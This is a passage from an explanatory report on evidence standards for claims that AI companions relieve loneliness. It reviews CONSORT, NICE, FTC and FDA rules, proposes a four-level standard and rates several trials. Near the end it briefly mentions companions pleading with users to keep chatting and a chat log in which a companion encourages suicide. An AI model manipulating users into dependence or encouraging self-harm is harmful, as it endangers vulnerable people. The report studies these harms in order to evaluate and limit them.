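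The advice trial provides weak evidence in the other direction. Giving GPT-4o personal details about its user raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 on the combined score (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08), compared with advice given without those details. Even the personalised advice did no better than a chat about hobbies. But the details came from a short questionnaire, whereas current assistants can draw on months of conversation, and the effect of that much personal knowledge is unknown.

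Updating a chatbot can also affect its users. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts before and after two updates, Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both drew complaints, but Replika users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health. Users who regarded either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for the old version. Reddit posts can't establish how common such distress is, but they point to a possible harm that a trial of one unchanging chatbot would miss.

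Users change as well. *Crisis Ahead?* points out that many participants in early robot experiments had encountered robots only in science fiction, and that people may react differently to the same robot once robots are common. The students who texted Sam had probably used chatbots before, unlike many of the people who tried Woebot in 2017. If a new trial finds a smaller benefit than an old one, the cause could be the model, the users or chance.

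Researchers can separate these explanations by testing an old and a new model on the same people at the same time, but they need access to the old model. Companies can withdraw models that run on their own servers, after which nobody can directly replicate a study that used them. Kirk and colleagues used a version of Llama that anyone can download, so another team could run the same chatbot years later. A comparison of old and new models would need many participants, because successive models may differ only slightly in their effects on wellbeing.

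## Evidence standards for claims of psychological benefit

Several organisations already publish rules about the evidence that health claims need. These would count against some of the weakest claims for AI companions, such as the 95% reduction in loneliness that New York's ageing agency announced for the talking robot ElliQ. But companies can avoid most of the rules by selling a companion as entertainment or a general wellness product.

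### Checklists for reporting a trial

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what researchers should report about a randomised trial. The latest version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, adds seven items and a section on open science. Researchers should say where to find the trial's registration, protocol and analysis plan, how to get the anonymised data, who funded the work and what conflicts of interest they have. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, they should now also describe how they assessed harms and handled missing data, and what each group actually received. Researchers testing an AI companion would therefore have to report how much participants used it and whether they checked for signs of dependence.

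The 2020 extension to CONSORT 2010, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items for trials of AI, such as the skills users need and how the trial handled the AI's inputs and outputs. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 later trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the items. However, only 3 of 52 journals explicitly endorsed or required the extension, and researchers often left out the version of the algorithm. The version is especially important for AI companions, because a company may replace the model before the paper appears.

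The checklists cover how a trial is reported, not how well it was designed, so a team could compare a chatbot with a waitlist for one week and still satisfy every item. The checklists don't apply to customer surveys that companies publish on their blogs, because those surveys aren't trials.

### What British health and care buyers look for

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) describes the evidence that health and care organisations should look for when they buy apps and other digital products. The version online in January 2026 dates from August 2022, and its use is voluntary.

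The evidence a product needs depends on its intended purpose. Tier A products save staff time or money. Tier B includes mood diaries and general health information, and Tier C includes products that give personalised guidance, diagnose or treat. Only Tier C products need evidence that they are effective. For a treatment, this means at least one high-quality study, preferably a randomised trial, that compares the product with current NHS care.

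A companion that gives personalised advice on healthy living would probably belong in the least demanding part of Tier C, where evaluations of real-world use can be enough. A companion that only provides company doesn't clearly fit any tier. The framework covers products that the health and care system buys, so it doesn't apply when people download Replika themselves.

The framework gives more useful guidance on product updates. In every tier, NICE wants the company and the buyer to agree on how they will track use and changes in performance, including how often the company plans to update its algorithms. If a new function changes the product's purpose and classification, the product needs a new evaluation.

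Care homes may soon have more suitable guidance. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital care technologies* describes an adaptation for adult social care, where outcomes such as dignity, independence and quality of life matter more. *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026) sets out a plan to design it with people who use care services and publish it in spring 2027. The examples so far include falls sensors and medication systems but not companion robots, and NICE will not assess individual products.

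### Advertising claims in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, has the most demanding existing rules. Its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* says that health claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Experts must have conducted and evaluated the research objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. For health benefits, this generally means randomised controlled trials. The standard is stricter when a benefit could be a placebo effect or when the condition varies naturally, and both apply to loneliness.

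Under the FTC's guidance, customer surveys are never enough to support a health claim. In one example, a company accurately reports that more than 75% of its customers noticed better memory after taking a supplement, but the survey still doesn't support the claim. If the FTC regards relief from loneliness as a health benefit, the 95% figure for ElliQ is also insufficient evidence. Adding "may" or "promising" doesn't make such a claim acceptable, because readers tend to take these words as praise.

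A disclaimer doesn't necessarily protect a company that makes a health claim. In one example, a phone app's description promises to improve acne with flashing lights, then adds that the app is "for entertainment purposes only". According to the FTC, the disclaimer contradicts the claim and can't cancel it. A company that advertises its companion as a remedy for loneliness would have the same problem if it also called the product entertainment.

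The FTC's 2022 guidance is staff advice, not law, and some lawyers think it goes too far. *Misguided*, an article from the law firm Kelley Drye, objects that the guidance abandons an earlier, more flexible standard by insisting on randomised trials. Harrison (2017) cites a court ruling that double-blind, placebo-controlled testing "is not a legal requirement for consumer products". A court might therefore accept weaker evidence than FTC staff want, but the ruling doesn't establish that a customer survey would be enough.

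Companies can still avoid the rule by not promising anything measurable. "A friend who is always there" isn't a claim about loneliness scores, although the FTC considers an advert's overall impression as well as its wording. As part of a study of the industry, the agency ordered seven companies that run companion chatbots to provide information about their advertising and safety practices in September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The study's report was still to come in June 2026, when Miller and Swift wrote in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (2026) that it would also inform the agency's enforcement.

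### Medical devices and wellness products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat disease. In November 2025, its advisers met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA's minutes, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), record that the chair excluded broadly available AI tools from the discussion. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression.

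For that chatbot, the committee wanted a stronger comparison than a waitlist. It also wanted researchers to measure how well patients function in daily life, not only their PHQ-9 depression scores, and how often the chatbot misses signs of danger. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that labels should warn against overuse. If companies wanted to sell such a chatbot without a prescription, the committee thought independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

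This is non-binding advice about a hypothetical product. A year later, the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office.

Most companions don't need authorisation, because their makers don't claim to treat a disease. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* policy (2026), issued on 6 January, the agency doesn't intend to check whether low-risk wellness products meet the requirements for medical devices. Makers can claim that a product reduces stress or boosts self-esteem, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. The maker of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise can even claim that this "may help living well with anxiety". The policy doesn't mention loneliness, but a companion sold for relaxation could plausibly qualify. Two apps could therefore hold identical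 conversations but face very different rules, depending on what their makers claim.

The FDA's wellness policy excludes technology that may be unsafe without specific controls. Its examples are physical hazards such as lasers and sunlamps, so it is unclear whether the policy would exclude a chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user. The FDA also states that qualifying as a wellness product doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

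Speakers at the 2025 meeting disagreed about this boundary. Sneha Dave of the group Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, argued that well-designed wellness products are low-risk and the existing rules adequate. Diana Zuckerman of the research group NCHR replied, in effect, that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that people regularly use general language models as mental health tools, so a rule based on the maker's intentions may not account for what the product does.

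### A proposed standard in four levels

The standard below is a proposal that no regulator or journal has adopted. The evidence it requires depends on what a company or researcher claims, not on whether the product is a medical device, a wellness app or a toy. A more ambitious claim needs stronger evidence, and a claim at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. The numbers are for people who finish the trial.

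| Claim | Minimum comparison | People per group | Duration | Main outcome | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: people feel better after a session | An ordinary activity of the same length | 175 | One session and a rating the next day | Mood or state loneliness | The company can run the trial |
| Level 2: people are better off after weeks | A light daily task, with no promise of the companion later | 180 | 8 weeks | A full wellbeing or loneliness questionnaire | Outside researchers control the data and publication |
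| Level 3: the companion's own features cause the benefit | The same product without those features | 180 to 730 | 8 weeks | As for Level 2 | As for Level 2, plus a replication by another team |
| Level 4: users benefit on balance over months | People who want the product but don't get the offer | 1,000 | 6 months | Overall wellbeing, with limits on harm set in advance | Two trials by teams with no financial stake |

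All four levels require random assignment. The thresholds are matters of judgement, but each has a reason behind it.

At Level 1, the comparison should be something people might normally do, such as watching a video, because sitting alone without a phone is too easy to beat. With 175 people per group, a trial can reliably detect an effect of d = 0.3. Looking for much smaller effects in a single session isn't very useful, because cues from the researchers could produce them. The next-day rating doesn't have to show a benefit, but it helps measure how long the relief lasts.

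Level 2 replaces the waitlist with a light task, such as writing one sentence a day in a journal, which gives the comparison group some reason to expect an improvement. The trial should last eight weeks because owners of the talking rabbit Karotz took about two months to get used to it, and warm chatbots' advantage over cold ones was still shrinking after four weeks. Researchers should wait at least a day after the last session before giving the final questionnaire, so that it doesn't measure only the relief from a recent chat. With 180 people per group and an adjustment for starting scores, the trial can detect a small effect (d = 0.2).

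Level 3 often needs more people because a feature may account for only part of the benefit. A sensible target is to detect half of the benefit found at Level 2. If that benefit was 0.4, the trial must detect 0.2, and 180 people per group are enough. If it was 0.2, the trial must detect 0.1 and needs about 730 per group, even with the adjustment. A second team should repeat the trial because the result depends heavily on how researchers remove the feature, which could leave a chatbot that is pleasantly dull or one that is infuriating.

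Level 4 is about people who choose the product, so researchers should recruit people who are thinking of getting one and randomly offer it to half of them. An intention-to-treat analysis then counts everyone who received the offer, including people who never use the companion, which dilutes the effect:

average effect of the offer = share who use the companion × effect on those users

The formula assumes that the offer does nothing for people who ignore it and that the other group doesn't get the companion elsewhere. With 1,000 people per group and the adjustment for starting scores, a trial can detect an average effect of about 0.09. If 45% of the people offered the companion use it, that average corresponds to a benefit of about 0.2 per user.

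Requiring two trials at this level is not unusually strict. At the FDA meeting, the campaign group Public Citizen asked for at least two well-designed randomised trials before the agency approves a psychotherapy chatbot (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026).

"On balance" also means that the companion mustn't do too much harm in other ways. Before the trial, researchers should set the largest acceptable increase in dependence and the largest acceptable loss of time with other people. The confidence intervals for both should then exclude anything worse.

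Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If none of the n users in a trial has a serious crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the trial would have a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For 1,000 users, this is 3 in 1,000, which would mean 7,500 people among Replika's 2.5 million users. A company making a Level 4 claim should also record serious incidents among all its users and let outside researchers check the records.

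Trials with frail people can't always be this big. A smaller trial with a clear result could support a claim provisionally, until another team repeats it.

### Requirements at every level

Seven requirements apply to all claims, including modest ones.

- The claim names the product version and the people tested. "A GPT-4 companion relieved loneliness for online survey-takers in 2024" is less catchy than "AI companions reduce loneliness", but readers can tell what it covers.
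- The team preregisters one primary outcome.
- Researchers measure expectations in both groups. They ask people how much they expect to improve once they know what they will be doing, and afterwards what they think the study was meant to show. Pushing some participants' answers in each direction can then show how much demand could explain.
- The paper reports dependence and harm, including how many people in each group got worse.
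- The researchers disclose who paid for the trial, who works for or owns shares in the company, who held the data and who could have stopped publication.
- They publish anonymised scores and the analysis code. Chat logs can stay private, because people may identify themselves in them.
- The company retests the product after a major change, such as a new language model, a much warmer manner or the removal of a feature that users rely on.

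The company could retest without repeating a six-month trial, by randomly giving users the old or the new version for one session and checking whether the two give equivalent relief, within d = 0.2. This takes about 430 people per group. If the new version passes, the old results could stand provisionally while a longer trial runs. If it fails, the company should withdraw the claim or test the new version properly. A short test can't detect slow changes, such as growing dependence, so passing it shouldn't extend the old results indefinitely.

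### Four trials against the standard

The table applies the four levels to the main trials of each kind. A trial isn't marked down for failing to meet requirements that nobody had proposed when it was run.

| Trial | Highest level | What it supports | Why not higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyle et al. (PARO) | Level 1, provisionally | Slightly more pleasure and less agitation during sessions than in usual care | No clear benefit in staff ratings, and no clear effect of the robotics on mood |
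| De Freitas et al. | Level 1 | Less loneliness straight after a chat | The longest experiment lasted a week, and the relief didn't build up |
| Kirk et al. | Level 1, for warmth only | A slightly better mood after talking to a warm chatbot than a cold one | No difference in emotional health at four weeks, and no randomised group without AI |
| Flourish | None in full, but close to Level 2 | A small lift in students' positive mood over six weeks | Waitlist comparison, no single primary outcome named in the paper, and company staff among the authors |

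None of the four gets past Level 1, but the levels do not rank quality. The PARO and warm-chatbot trials both used comparisons suited to Level 3, which are much more demanding than a waitlist. They stay at Level 1 mainly because no lasting benefit appeared. A better-designed trial might move the Flourish app to Level 2.

De Freitas and colleagues also have good evidence that a friendly manner contributes to relief within one session. A company could accurately claim this if it didn't imply that the relief lasts.

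### Is this too much to ask?

Cost is a serious problem for small companies, and at the FDA meeting the head of one software firm described the financial hurdles they already face. But Level 1 is cheap for chatbots. Paying 350 people $12 an hour for a 20-minute trial costs $1,400, plus fees and staff time. Level 4 would cost far more, but a company needs it only if it wants to claim that its users' lives are better. The FTC weighs the cost of research against the value of the information, but warns that high costs don't entitle an advertiser to make any claim it likes. Robots are more expensive to test, but several teams could pool their results.

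Testing to this standard would also be slow compared with how often models change. A company might replace its model twice during a six-month trial. Zuckerman told the FDA meeting that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, suggested that developers should test continuously while the agency audits how they do it. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers a technical interface for testing each model.

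These ideas would make retesting faster, but they can't produce six months of evidence about a model released last week. If a company changes its product too quickly for anyone to learn its long-term effects, the company doesn't know them either. It can still report what an earlier version did and give the date.

Nobody can fully blind a trial of an AI companion. The FTC asks researchers to blind a study as far as possible and limit bias in other ways. Participants can try one of two versions without knowing how the other differs, and coders can rate videos or transcripts without knowing the hypothesis. Where blinding isn't possible, researchers can measure participants' expectations to gauge how large the resulting bias might be. These methods are less convincing than a placebo, so small effects on questionnaires deserve more doubt than they would in a drug trial.

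Even if wellness apps are low-risk, as Hull argues, false claims about them can do harm, because a lonely person may choose an app over something that would have helped more. A companion can still be worth having simply because people enjoy it, and the standard doesn't prevent anyone from selling one on that basis. Nobody expects a novelist to run a trial before publishing a comforting book either. But if the seller of either product advertised a 95% reduction in loneliness, customers could fairly ask for evidence.

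### The same levels for harm

"Chatbots make people lonelier" is a claim about effects over weeks or months, so it needs evidence at Level 2 or above. The French trial of 12,365 adults comes close and has far more people than Level 2 requires, but it falls short because it lasted four weeks instead of eight and its comparison group had no daily task. The Flourish trial also falls short of Level 2, for a claim of benefit. The year-long survey of Character.AI users doesn't reach any level because it didn't randomly assign people, though it is useful for deciding what to test next.

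A single case, such as a chat log in which a companion encourages suicide, can prove without a trial that something happened, but it doesn't reach any level of evidence, whether it counts for or against companions.

Researchers can't ethically expose people to something they expect to do serious harm, so a rule that accepted only ordinary trials would make some harms impossible to prove. Often they can instead test what happens when the suspected cause is removed. If they suspect that a companion's pleas to keep chatting make users dependent, they can remove the pleas for a random half of existing users and see whether those users do better. Where even that isn't feasible, strong observational evidence may be the best available. The FTC accepts such evidence for claims of benefit when experts in the field do and trials aren't feasible, and the same exception should apply to claims of harm.

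### Acting on weaker evidence

It can still be right to act before a harm reaches Level 2. A decision depends on what the action costs and what it might prevent, as well as on how likely the harm is. In simple terms, a measure is worth taking if

probability that the harm is real × harm the measure would then prevent > cost of the measure

Suppose that a measure would prevent 100 units of harm if companions really do make crises worse. Showing suicidal users a crisis line might cost 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 1%. Closing the app to all adults might cost 60 units in lost comfort and in distress among people attached to their companions, so it would need a probability above 60%. (The numbers are invented, and in practice people will disagree about all of them.)

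There is a reasonable case for many of the new US laws, because preventing a chatbot from encouraging self-harm takes little away from anyone. Lawmakers don't need to know whether companions make the average user lonelier to justify such a rule. State legislatures introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that more than 35 states have introduced or passed restrictions to stop companions encouraging self-harm or sexual content.

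The case for broad bans is weaker. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against moral panic and recommends safeguards that target documented harms without cutting children off from beneficial tools. This is sensible for harms that a chat log can document, but a log doesn't record a teenager gradually giving up seeing friends, and waiting for documentation could mean acting only after the damage is done. The claim that these tools are beneficial also needs evidence, and the FDA's advisers wanted a much higher standard of evidence for children than for adults.

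Acting on weak evidence can be justified to provide a benefit as well as to prevent harm. A charity may be right to lend a robot cat to an isolated man for a month, for example, if the loan is cheap and he can give the cat back. The case for acting early is stronger for serious harm because some serious harm, such as death, is irreversible, while waiting a year to prove a benefit loses a year of that benefit.

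Precautionary measures can fail or backfire. Tom Maddox, one of the FDA's advisers, argued that reminding people they are talking to a machine won't by itself stop them from trusting it too much. A warning that companions cause loneliness might make some users feel worse, and suddenly removing a feature can distress people who depend on it. Lawmakers could set an expiry date for such measures and require companies to try them first on a random half of users, which would show within a few months whether they help.
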